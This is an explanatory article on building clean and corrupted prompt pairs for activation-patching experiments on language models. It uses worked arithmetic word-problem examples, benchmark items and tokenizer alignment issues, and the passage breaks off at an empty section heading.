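# Turning natural reasoning benchmark items into clean and corrupted pairs for activation patching

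## What activation patching needs from a pair of prompts

Activation patching is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt but replaces chosen activations, the numbers computed between input and output, with those recorded on another prompt. The effect on the output shows whether the replaced activations carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the technique as an application of causal mediation analysis, in which a researcher sets an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input and observes what changes. Other papers call activation patching causal tracing or interchange intervention.

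The clean prompt is the original item, on which the model shows the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt is an edited version of that item, usually a well-formed question with a different answer. A patching experiment can only find things that differ between the two prompts, so careful measurement can't make up for a badly made pair.

### Tokens, layers and logits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. A stack of layers updates these vectors. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.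 After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit gives a token a higher probability of coming next.

A patch copies an activation vector from one run to the same location in the other. The location is specified by a layer, a token position and often a component, such as one attention head. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so all activations before the first changed token are identical in both runs, and patching them has no effect.

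### Three runs and one score

Take the problem "Tom has 7 marbles and finds 2. How many marbles does he have now?", with the answer 9. Changing "finds 2" to "finds 1" gives a corrupted prompt with the answer 8. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
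2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher records its logits.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored clean value.

The researcher repeats the patched run for every layer, position or component of interest and plots the effects as a map.

The usual measure is the logit difference (LD): the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. For Tom's marbles it is the logit of "9" minus the logit of "8" in all three runs. It should be positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted run. The recovery score then expresses how much of the gap between those two runs a patch restores:

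recovery score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The patch closed 3.5 of the 7-point gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so the recovery score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch closed none of the gap and 1 means it closed all of it, though scores can fall outside that range.

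A score of 0.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that when the logit difference runs from −x to x, a patch can recover half of it just by wiping out the logits, since a model with no preference has a logit difference of zero. In the marbles example, a patch that made the model indifferent between 8 and 9 would score 3/7, or about 0.43, without carrying any information about the number 2. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore recommend in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers also check the logit of each answer separately. The patch has probably carried over information from the clean run if the logit of "9" rises, but it may only have damaged the computation if just the logit of "8" falls.

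Both papers still prefer the logit difference to the alternatives, because it cancels out whatever affects the two answers equally. For example, a component that makes the model more likely to produce any number raises the logits of "8" and "9" together, so the difference between them doesn't change. Probability doesn't cancel out these shared effects, and it responds unevenly to changes in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so such a component could lower it by 0.03 at most. The experiment found both attention heads known to act this way when it used logit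 difference, but only one when it used probability.

Researchers vary the formula to suit their material. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, a study of multiple-choice answering, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) use only the clean answer's logit in the formula. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, so that a number spanning several tokens is scored as a whole. Scores from these versions are not directly comparable.

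### The two directions

The three-run procedure above copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies corrupted activations into the clean run and checks whether the clean behaviour breaks, which tests whether an activation is necessary.

Denoising and noising can give opposite results. If a component C works only when it receives input from both A and B, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. If C needs only one of the two, as happens when a model has a backup for some function, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one has no effect because the other takes over. A researcher who ran only one direction would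 conclude in one of these cases that A and B did not matter.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked this out for circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carry out a given behaviour. They add a case in which the inputs sum, and derive that noising fully recovers AND and summing arrangements but not OR ones, while denoising fully recovers OR and summing arrangements but not AND ones. Most circuit-finding methods use noising, so they tend to leave out backup paths. Chen and colleagues run both and use the differences between the results to tell the arrangements apart.

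A high denoising score also does not show where the model computed the answer. An activation in a late layer already reflects the clean layers before it, so patching it restores their contribution too. The result is trivial at the extremes, since patching the changed token before the first layer recreates the clean prompt, and patching the final position after the last layer copies the clean answer. The informative results lie in between. Nanda's example is the indirect object identification task (IOI), in which a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". His corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the information that separates the prompts stays at that second name through the early layers and moves to the final position at about layers 7 and 8. Patching across layers and positions shows where that information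 is but, as Nanda stresses, not what the model computes with it.

### Why researchers replace words instead of adding noise

The corruption has to stop the model from giving the clean answer. In 2022, Meng and colleagues did this in a study of how models recall facts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. Another approach replaces those tokens with similar ones, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods and recommended replacing tokens, and much current practice comes from that recommendation.

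On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of prompts, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, which nearly vanished with word replacement. Across settings, peak values were two to five times higher with noise. This difference alone doesn't show which result is right, and Zhang and Nanda did not claim that the noise results were illusory.

Their arithmetic test is closer to word problems. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two solved sums followed by an unsolved one, and discarded the prompts on which its top answer was wrong. The corrupted prompt either replaced both numbers in the last sum with random ones from the same range or added noise to them. They then patched one MLP layer at a time at the last token. The pattern reversed for addition and subtraction, where replacing the numbers gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four. For multiplication,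 the two methods nearly matched. Because the difference between the methods changes direction with the task, no fixed correction could turn a noise result into a replacement result.

One argument against noise is that it seems to disrupt the model's mechanism as well as remove the information, probably because the model was not trained on such inputs. Zhang and Nanda studied the heads that copy the correct name to the output on IOI sentences. On clean prompts, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on that name. After word replacement they behaved the same way with the two names' roles exchanged, but under noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the components that steer these heads recovered the entire logit difference after word replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. A simpler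 objection is that a noised prompt has no answer of its own, so they had to take one from the word-replacement pair to compute a logit difference.

These experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and only patched clean activations into corrupted runs. Later work has kept the main recommendations. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) follow Zhang and Nanda's advice to use the logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They also supply fixed counterfactual prompts (another name for corrupted prompts) with every item, so that every method is tested on the same contrast. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that adopted those prompts. Mueller and colleagues also found that counterfactual prompts led to better circuits than replacing activations with average values, but they expected this because they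 scored the circuits with the same kind of prompt.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers working on larger models often estimate the effects from gradients instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises combining patching with other evidence, including held-out families of prompts and control patches of unrelated states. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) still uses noise, at the strength that Meng and colleagues chose. Zhang and Nanda themselves allow for it where a researcher cannot align the tokens or find suitable replacements, and natural test items often present these difficulties.

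### The corrupted prompt decides what the experiment locates

Activation patching locates the parts of a model that handle the differences between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark and recall its city. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the prompt's language, while the parts that recall the fact may stay the same. To locate the part that determines which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves, they keep the Colosseum in both prompts and end one with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of". None of these experiments locates the parts that handle what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the sentence states a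 location.

The problem about Tom's marbles can be changed in similar ways. Changing "finds 2" to "finds 1" lets patching trace a quantity. Changing "finds" to "loses" makes the answer 5 and lets patching trace the operation, or at least the verb that signals it. Changing "Tom" to "Sam" leaves the answer at 9, so there is no second answer to use in a logit difference.

The choice of corruption can hide known components. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject in IOI sentences, they missed at least two of the three heads that write the correct name to the output. When they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, nearly every combination of method and metric found all three. Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes for exploring a model, because they show what each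 component tracks, and a broad range of prompts for confirming a circuit, so that every variable in the hypothesis is tested.

### Benchmark items as raw material

Four benchmarks supply many of the natural items researchers might want to pair. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. SVAMP contains 1,000 shorter word problems, created by varying existing ones to expose models that rely on surface cues. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains multiple-choice grade-school science questions, divided into an Easy set of about 5,000 and a Challenge set of about 2,500. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

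Researchers have patched models on natural benchmark items much less often than on sentences like those in IOI. Mueller and colleagues describe their work as the first causal investigation of language models on ARC. Even in that work, the edits that change the correct answer alter only the letters or order of the options, not the scientific content.

### Four conditions for a usable pair

In a good pair, the two prompts differ in one relevant way, their tokens align, their answers are known and distinguishable, and the model answers both correctly.

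The pair should have one relevant change, meaning that the prompts differ in the fact under study and in nothing else that affects the answer. Nanda's reason is that any prompt activates many circuits at once. On an IOI sentence, some detect that the text is English, some track how common each name is, and others predict that a name comes next. If the prompts match in these respects, these circuits do nearly the same thing in both runs and contribute little to the difference between them. Zhang and Nanda's arithmetic pairs would not meet this requirement because they replaced both numbers, so a patch that restores the answer could be carrying either operand or the sum.

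Token alignment means that each position in one prompt plays the same role as the matching position in the other. Patching copies activations by position, so one extra token early in the corrupted prompt shifts everything after it, and the researcher may paste the vector for a verb over the vector for a number. Zhang and Nanda required equal token counts in their factual pairs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) likewise excludes examples whose clean and corrupted versions differ in length, and leaves two types of corruption out of its patching analysis because they change the token count. Equal length is necessary but not sufficient, because two 30-token sentences can still have their numbers in different positions. The way a model splits numbers into tokens also complicates alignment.

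The researcher must also know both answers, and the answers must differ at the token where the score is measured. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, 41 and 47 begin with the same token, and a logit difference at that token is always zero. One remedy is to constrain the output, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does by adding the same short list of permitted answers to both prompts so that the next token differs in a meaningful way. Some useful corruptions don't need a second answer. For finding circuits on IOI, Mueller and colleagues introduce a third name, which leaves the sentence with no correct completion. Such a prompt removes the behaviour, but the researcher cannot use it to show that a patch moved the model from one right answer to another.

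Whether a pair meets the last condition depends on the model. Suppose a model still prefers 9 after the edit to Tom's problem, with a logit difference of 3 on the corrupted prompt. The gap from the clean value of 4 is now 1 instead of 7, and a patch that adds half a logit scores 0.5 instead of 0.07. In their experiments on locating specific variables, Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model gets either the original or a counterfactual wrong. *Failure by Interference* (2025), on errors in closing brackets, uses a looser filter, under which the model must prefer the corrupted answer to the clean one on the counterfactual prompt. This guarantees a change of preference but not a correct answer. The stricter filter removes a lot of data. Llama-3.1 8B, one of the stronger models in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, answers 93% of ARC Easy questions and 79% of ARC Challenge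 questions correctly, so about a fifth of the harder set is lost before any editing. The remaining items are also the ones that are easier for the model.

People write questions to test a reader and have no reason to prepare a matching version, so their questions tend to break these conditions. A number in a GSM8K problem may feed several steps, and changing it can make a later step impossible, such as sharing 7 marbles equally among 3 friends. A word's natural replacement often has a different number of tokens. The answer key covers only the original question, so someone has to work out the new answer, which may not be among the options if the question is multiple-choice. Template problems, which fill names and numbers into a fixed sentence pattern, avoid most of these difficulties by design.

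Pairing can fail altogether with less controlled material. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an attempt to build contrasting runs for an agent that navigates websites by removing the action it had chosen. Only 38% of the removals produced the hallucinated action that the contrast required. One step later, the original and edited runs chose the same action in 28% of pairs. By then the runs were usually on different parts of the website, so they no longer had a matching state to patch.

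## Choosing the one fact to change in a word problem

A single-fact change alters one stated quantity, relation or premise and leaves every other fact the same. In a word problem, the changed fact is usually a number, an operation or a name. As in the example of Tom's marbles, changing a number lets you use patching to trace a quantity, and changing a verb lets you trace the operation. If you change a name, what you can trace depends on what the name refers to.

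In one SVAMP item, Paco has 26 salty cookies and 17 sweet ones. He eats 14 sweet and 9 salty cookies, and the task is to find how many salty cookies he has left. The answer is 26 − 9 = 17.

- **A number.** If Paco eats 5 salty cookies instead of 9, the answer becomes 21.
- **An operation.** If he bakes the cookies instead of eating them, the answer becomes 35.
- **A name.** Changing "Paco" to "Luis" leaves the answer at 17, so the pair is useful only as a control. Changing "salty" to "sweet" in the question makes the answer 3, and patching can trace how the model selects the numbers that belong to the thing named.

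When a problem involves several people and asks about one, their names work like the word "salty". In the IOI sentences that Mueller and colleagues edited, swapping the two names in the opening clause doesn't change the answer, but replacing the name in the main clause with the other name does.

The 17 sweet cookies in the same item are a distractor, so changing that number doesn't change the answer. The correct answer is also 17, so a patch that raises the logit of "17" may have carried over a copied number rather than the result of the subtraction. The word "left" in the question is also a problem, because it still implies a loss after "ate" becomes "baked".

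### Changing the operation or the numbers

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) built pairs of both kinds to study what happens when a model answers a word problem immediately, without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). They hypothesized that the model first works out which calculation the problem calls for ("abstraction") and then carries it out ("computation").

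Cheng and colleagues began with behavioural tests on GSM8K and SVAMP. On GSM8K, models were better at writing down the right expression than at calculating its value. On average, letting four of the models reason in writing raised their accuracy by 59 percentage points on the calculations, but by only 7 on forming expressions from problems with letters in place of numbers. These tests used a separate prompt for each skill, so they couldn't show whether a model goes through both steps when it simply answers. The researchers used patching to investigate that.

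Cheng and colleagues used a proprietary language model to write 1,200 templates, 150 for each of eight calculations. Four of the calculations use one operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division), and four combine two additions or subtractions. The templates come in matched sets that keep the scenario and change the operation. In one pair, a child finds some seashells and then either finds more the next day or loses some to the tide. The researchers filled the templates with 30 first names and whole numbers up to 50 to make 3,600 problems.

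They made two kinds of pairs from these. Operation pairs have the same numbers but different operations. For example, a problem about buying calls for 5 + 3 = 8, and its partner about eating calls for 5 − 3 = 2. Number pairs have the same operation but different numbers, such as 5 + 3 = 8 and 11 + 7 = 18. For both kinds, they patched the attention output, the MLP output and the output of the whole layer, one layer at a time and only at the last token. They measured the effect with the recovery score.

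In Llama-3 8B, the effect of patching attention and whole layers began to rise at about layer 13 on the operation pairs. On the number pairs, it rose at layers 15 and 16, and the MLP effect peaked at layer 18. Cheng and colleagues interpret this to mean that the operation reaches the last token at layers 13–14, the operands reach it at layers 15–16, and the calculation starts at layer 18. A second method, which converts intermediate activations into scores for vocabulary words, gave the same order: at the last token, scores rose first for words such as "add", then for the operands, and then for the answer. The order was the same in Qwen 2.5 7B, with the operation at layers 18–20 and the calculation from layers 22–23, and in Qwen 2.5 14B, with the operation at layers 29–32 and the calculation from layer 36.

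Patching only the last token avoids an alignment problem, because the matched templates often differ in length and wording before that point. It also limits the finding to when information is available at the end of the prompt. The model may have worked out the operation earlier, for example at the verb.

Strictly speaking, many of these pairs change more than one fact. The number pairs replace both operands, as Zhang and Nanda's did, whereas comparing 5 + 3 with 5 + 7 would isolate the second number. The operation pairs often rewrite a whole clause, and those for multiplication and division can also change the question. One such template gives a glacier's daily retreat and asks for the total, while its partner gives the total and asks for the daily average. Some generated pairs may also be mislabeled. One printed example treats saving photos to a drive as adding to its free space.

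### An answer that belongs to neither prompt

A high recovery score on an operation pair has at least two explanations. Patching may restore the clean answer because the activation contains the instruction to add, or because it already contains the answer 8.

To separate these explanations, Cheng and colleagues changed the operation and the numbers together. The clean prompt called for 5 + 3 and the corrupted prompt for 11 − 7. A patched run can then combine them in four ways:

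| Operation from | Numbers from | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Clean prompt | 5 + 3 | 8 |
| Corrupted prompt | Corrupted prompt | 11 − 7 | 4 |
| Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | 11 + 7 | 18 |
| Corrupted prompt | Clean prompt | 5 − 3 | 2 |

If the activation at layers 13–14 holds the operation but not yet the operands, patching it should make the model calculate 11 + 7. Cheng and colleagues therefore tracked the log-probability of "18". It began to rise when they patched layer 13, peaked at layer 14 and fell at layer 15, where the patch starts to bring in the clean operands. The log-probability of "8" rose from layer 13 and levelled off by layer 18, while that of "4" fell after layer 13.

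This is stronger evidence than recovery alone because 18 is the answer to neither prompt. The patch can't have copied it from the clean run, and the corrupted run wouldn't be expected to produce it without the patch. The simplest explanation is that the later layers applied the clean operation to the corrupted numbers. Damage to the computation alone wouldn't make 18 more likely than other wrong numbers. A recovery score based on "8" and "4" would have missed the effect, since its formula doesn't include "18".

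The separation isn't perfect. The log-probability of "8" was already rising at layer 13, before the operands were supposed to arrive, so the activation there may contain more than the operation. A rise in log-probability also doesn't measure how often the model would have answered 18.

A second version of the test addresses the first of these concerns. The clean prompt used letters, so that its answer was x − y, and the corrupted prompt called for 5 + 3. The clean run therefore had no numerical operands or answer to carry over. Patching still raised the log-probability of "2", the result of 5 − 3, from layer 13 onwards, and "2" overtook "8" at about layer 15. The results were nearly identical whether the two prompts came from matched or unrelated templates. Patching in multiplication or division also changed the prediction on addition problems. These results make it unlikely that the effect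 depends on the particular story or on hidden copies of the clean numbers.

The writer has to choose numbers that keep the competing answers distinct. For example, a corrupted prompt that called for 12 − 4 would also have the answer 8.

A predicted third answer can also fail to appear. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used two-step sums in which the first equation gives an intermediate value and the second uses it. If a model carries that value forward through the tokens after the first equation, replacing the activations there with those from another problem should produce the answer that the other problem's intermediate value would give. Merin replaced the whole state at five positions and at every layer, in problems the model had answered correctly without written steps. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at an operand's own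 token produced the expected change in 88–90% of pairs, so the intervention worked.

### From templates to benchmark questions

Cheng and colleagues tested behaviour on GSM8K and SVAMP and extracted the expression behind each GSM8K question, but they patched only template problems. They did this mainly because models often fail multi-step problems when they have to answer in a single pass, and these failures could confound the analysis. Llama-3 8B solved only 16.5% of the templates with two operations, so they excluded the model from that part of the study. They also say that common patching techniques analyse a single output token, and that extending them to multi-step reasoning remains an open challenge. Keeping the numbers at 50 or below also avoided problems with how models split numbers into tokens.

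These reasons explain the absence of GSM8K better than that of SVAMP. SVAMP problems need one operation, and even the 1-billion-parameter Llama model did well on their arithmetic. But a researcher would still have had to write a matching partner for each SVAMP question, whereas the templates already provided one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) shows that patching works on real SVAMP questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both runs contain the same question, preceded by an example that shows worked reasoning in the clean run and only an answer in the corrupted run. Because the runs differ in prompting style, comparing them can't show where the model represents any particular fact in the question.

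Merin comes closer to a single-fact change on natural items. Merin took 77 GSM8K questions, chose a number with at least two digits in each, and made ten copies of the question that differed only in that number's last digit. Some questions had more than one such number, so there were 137 sets of copies. Each digit was a separate token in the models studied, so the copies in a set differed in only one token.

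Merin then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. When Merin first subtracted the average activation of each set, a probe at the last token of the prompt identified the changed digit with an average accuracy of 79–88% in three of the models and 92–97% in the fourth. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was 12–27% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

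Merin also inserted an irrelevant sentence into the questions and varied a number in it. In one model, a probe trained on relevant numbers still identified the irrelevant digit 78–97% of the time. A probe identified an irrelevant colour word 99–100% of the time. An edit therefore changes the activations at the end of the prompt whether or not the answer depends on it, and changing a name would probably do the same. Because of this, a difference between the clean and corrupted activations doesn't show that the model uses the edited fact, and the researcher has to see the output change.

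Merin's probes only had to identify the digit, so it didn't matter whether each copy had a sensible answer. A patching pair needs two correct answers, which makes editing a number in a natural question much harder.

### Changing one digit or a carry

Bare sums allow more precise edits than word problems. Mueller and colleagues provide seven edited versions of each sum in MIB. For 27 + 64 = 91 they are as follows, with a last column that compares each edited sum with the original:

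| Intended change | Edited sum | Answer | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones digit of the first number | 24 + 64 | 88 | The carry into the tens disappears |
| Ones digit of the second number | 27 + 61 | 88 | The carry into the tens disappears |
| Tens digit of the first number | 47 + 64 | 111 | A carry into the hundreds appears |
| Tens digit of the second number | 27 + 44 | 71 | No carry changes |
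| Carry from the ones | 21 + 60 | 81 | Both ones digits change |
| Carry from the tens | 77 + 64 | 141 | The first tens digit changes |
| Both numbers, at random | 42 + 29 | 71 | Almost every digit changes |

Three of the four single-digit edits also change a carry. To trace only the first ones digit, a researcher could use 28 + 64 = 92, which keeps the carry. The edit to the carry from the ones is more carefully controlled. It keeps both tens digits of the input and changes both ones digits so that the answer still ends in 1.

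A researcher can't directly edit a quantity that the prompt never states, such as the carry in an addition. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry using the same logic as the test that yields 18. They used 17 + 25 = 42, which has a carry, and 30 + 47 = 77, which has none. If a patch from the second sum into the first transferred only the absence of a carry, the model should answer 32, which is the answer to neither sum.

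Pairs designed to change only the carry seemed to locate it in Llama-3.1 8B, at the last token in the middle layers. But in those pairs the tens digit of the answer changes whenever the carry does, so the activation probably represented the tens digit. The method failed completely on random sums, in which the two can vary separately. The narrower pairs therefore gave the more misleading result.

### A question that repeats a quantity

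Stated facts in a natural question can also depend on each other. In one GSM8K item, reprinted in *PaceReasoner* (2026), someone wants to add 10 litres of orange drink, which is two-thirds water, to 15 litres of pineapple drink, which is three-fifths water, but spills 1 litre of the orange drink while pouring. The solver must find how much water is in "the remaining 24 liters", a total that follows from the other three volumes.

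The remaining 9 litres of orange drink contain 6 litres of water, and the 15 litres of pineapple drink contain 9 litres of water, so the answer is 15 litres. The number 24 adds no information, because it is the total volume of the two drinks. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote this item with letters, they gave the 24 its own letter, but their answer expression doesn't use it.

Suppose a researcher changes the spill to 4 litres. The remaining 6 litres of orange drink contain 4 litres of water, which brings the total water to 13 litres. But the mixture now has a volume of 21 litres, while the question still refers to 24, so the right answer is unclear. Someone who ignores the 24 gets 13. The solution program printed in *PaD* (2023) multiplies the proportion of water in the mixture by 24, which gives 15 for the original question but would give about 14.9 for this one. Without an agreed corrupted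 answer, the logit difference has no clear meaning.

Changing 24 to 21 repairs the question, but the prompts now differ in two quantities, and also in "liter" and "liters", since the original spill was a single litre. If the researcher restores the clean activation at the size of the spill, the prompt still contains 21, and the model could use it to work out that 4 litres are missing. A weak effect at that position would therefore not show that the model ignores the spill's size.

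Changing three-fifths to two-fifths causes no such trouble. The pineapple drink then contains 6 litres of water, the answer is 12, and there are still 24 litres in total. The same approach can be applied to every number in the question:

| Fact changed | Correct answer | Does the 24 have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Orange drink: 10 to 13 litres | 17 | Yes, to 27 |
| Water in orange drink: two-thirds to one-third | 12 | No |
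| Spill: 1 to 4 litres | 13 | Yes, to 21 |
| Pineapple drink: 15 to 20 litres | 18 | Yes, to 29 |
| Water in pineapple drink: three-fifths to two-fifths | 12 | No |
| Stated total: 24 to 21 litres | Unclear | It contradicts the other facts |

Both fraction edits change the answer from 15 to 12, so a researcher can compare them using the same two answer tokens. Locations that matter for only one pair are more likely to be tracking the fraction changed in that pair, while locations that matter for both may be handling the total.

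The easiest fact to change isn't always the best one for the experiment. A common mistake on this item is subtracting the spilled litre as if it were pure water, which gives 14.67 litres. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) includes an example in which a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model was given this faulty reasoning. Its output rounded the result up to 15, with the stated reason that the amount had to be a whole number, and was marked correct. After the change to two-fifths, the same mistake gives 11.67, which rounds to the correct answer of 12, so a model that misunderstands the spill could pass on both prompts. Changing the spill to 4 litres also makes the mistake give 11.67, but the correct answer is then 13, so rounding up would no longer hide the error.

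A researcher studying how the model handles the spill thus has a reason to accept the second edit. Alternatively, the researcher can remove the repeated total from both prompts and ask how much water is in the mixture. The researcher can then change only the spill, but the clean prompt is no longer the published item, so the researcher has to check again that the model can solve it.

### Listing what depends on what

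The orange-drink item suggests that researchers should list the stated facts and mark which depend on others before choosing an edit. In this item, the 24 depends on the two starting volumes and the spill, and nothing else in the text depends on the fractions. A fact can change alone if it doesn't follow from other stated facts and no stated fact follows from it. If another fact follows from it, both have to change, and the researcher should treat the pair as having two edits when interpreting the results.

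Searching the text for digits isn't enough to make this list. Another GSM8K question that Cheng and colleagues include gives the relative ages of Adrian, Harriet and Zack, and asks for the average age of "the three in three years". The first "three" depends on the number of people named, so changing it to "four" makes the question contradictory. The second is the number of years, which is independent, and changing it to "five" raises the answer from 45 to 47. Their version with letters leaves both words unchanged.

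Some dependencies aren't stated in the text. In a third question, Jerry's red chickens lay 3 eggs a day each and his white chickens lay 5. He collects 42 eggs a day and has 2 more white chickens than red ones, so he has 4 red chickens. No number is repeated, but changing the total to 43 eggs would give him 4.125 red chickens. Each additional red chicken also means one more white one, so the total has to change in steps of 8. A total of 50 eggs, for example, gives an answer of 5. The list therefore has to include unstated conditions, such as whole numbers of animals and amounts that can't fall below zero.

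A word problem can also signal its operation more than once. Paco's cookies are "left" and the orange-drink mixture is "remaining", and both words imply that something has been lost. The seashell templates avoid this by asking how many shells the child has "now", which fits either operation. To change the operation in a natural word problem, the writer often has to replace the verb and use a neutral question in both prompts.

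## Keeping the two prompts aligned token by token

Patching copies activations by position, so after choosing which fact to change, the researcher has to align the edited prompt with the original. A harmless rewording can break this alignment. Suppose the original sentence is "A ticket costs $5 and Tom needs 3." and the edited version has "5 dollars" instead of "$5". The meaning is the same. But in Llama 3, "$5" takes two tokens and "5 dollars" takes three, because the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats the space before a number as a token of its own. The two versions match for three tokens and then continue like this:

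| Position | Version with "$5" | Version with "5 dollars" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $ | (space) |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | and | dollars |
| 7 | Tom | and |
| 8 | needs | Tom |
| 9 | (space) | needs |
| 10 | 3 | (space) |
| 11 | . | 3 |
| 12 | | . |

The 5 still lines up, but every later token has moved by one position. A researcher who patches position 10 to trace the number of tickets will replace the vector for a space with the vector for "3". The edited prompt's "3" stays at position 11, so the patch may have little effect even if the model depends on that number. At other positions, the mismatch can disrupt the model's output in a way that looks like a real effect.

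A language model can introduce such rewordings by accident when it writes the corrupted prompts. Some researchers reword questions deliberately. For example, *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses patching to diagnose failures on meaning-preserving versions of GSM8K questions.

### How tokenisers split numbers, prices and negations

An edit that keeps the prompts aligned in one model can misalign them in another, because each model family has its own tokeniser. GPT-2 attaches the space to the number that follows and stores many numbers whole. Llama 3 cuts digits into groups of up to three, and Qwen 2.5 gives every digit its own token. Both of these newer tokenisers keep the space before a number separate. In the middle of a sentence, these rules give the following token counts:

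| Text | GPT-2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1741 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| $5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 dollars | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| is | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| is not, isn't | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| can, cannot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing 9 to 12 keeps the prompt the same length in GPT-2 and Llama 3 but adds a token in Qwen 2.5. Negating "is" adds a token in all three, but changing "can" to "cannot" doesn't. A writer can also put a filler word where the negation will go. "The door is now open" and "The door is not open" have the same length because "now" and "not" are one token each.

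The way a model splits numbers can determine whether it can do the task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a two-digit number greater than 41. GPT-2 Small splits these years into two two-digit tokens, and it answered every prompt correctly. Llama 3 splits them into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so it was presumably not trained on one two-digit token followed by another. Its accuracy was 0%, and the researchers left it out of that task.

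Common first names are easier to align than rarer names and technical terms, which usually split into several tokens. Haklay and colleagues list "Kimberly", "Elizabeth" and "Jennifer" as one token each.

### Equal length with mismatched roles

The ticket sentence causes a different problem in GPT-2. Both "$5" and "5 dollars" take two tokens, so the two versions have equal lengths. But the fourth tokens are "$" and "5", and the fifth are "5" and "dollars". Patching the fourth position therefore replaces the activation for the number with the activation for the currency sign.

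Two shifts can also cancel out. In Qwen 2.5, changing 9 to 12 adds a token, and changing 15 to 8 later in the same problem removes one. The two prompts are then the same length, but every token between the two numbers is off by one position. This can happen whenever an edit to one fact requires an edit to another, as it did with the orange drink.

A better check is to compare the two token lists position by position. After a single-fact change, they should differ only at that fact's tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* includes a comparison of this kind in experiments on how models recover from corrupted inputs. The researchers corrupted questions by deleting words, inserting irrelevant sentences, replacing words with function words such as "the" and "of", or shuffling the letters inside words.

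The patching experiments used only pairs of equal length, which ruled out deletion and insertion. Every position where the tokens differed counted as corrupted. At each layer tested, the experiments restored the clean activations at all the corrupted positions together, and then separately at all the other positions. In science questions, commonsense questions and reading comprehension, the corrupted positions had the larger effect per position in early layers, while the unchanged positions had the larger effect in later layers.

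The exclusions limit what this result covers. Replacing a word with a function word, which is normally a single token, preserves the prompt's length only if the original word is a single token too, so the remaining pairs probably contain more common words and lighter corruption than the full set. Word deletion, one of the two most damaging kinds of corruption in the accuracy tests, is missing from the patching results.

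### Making the lengths match

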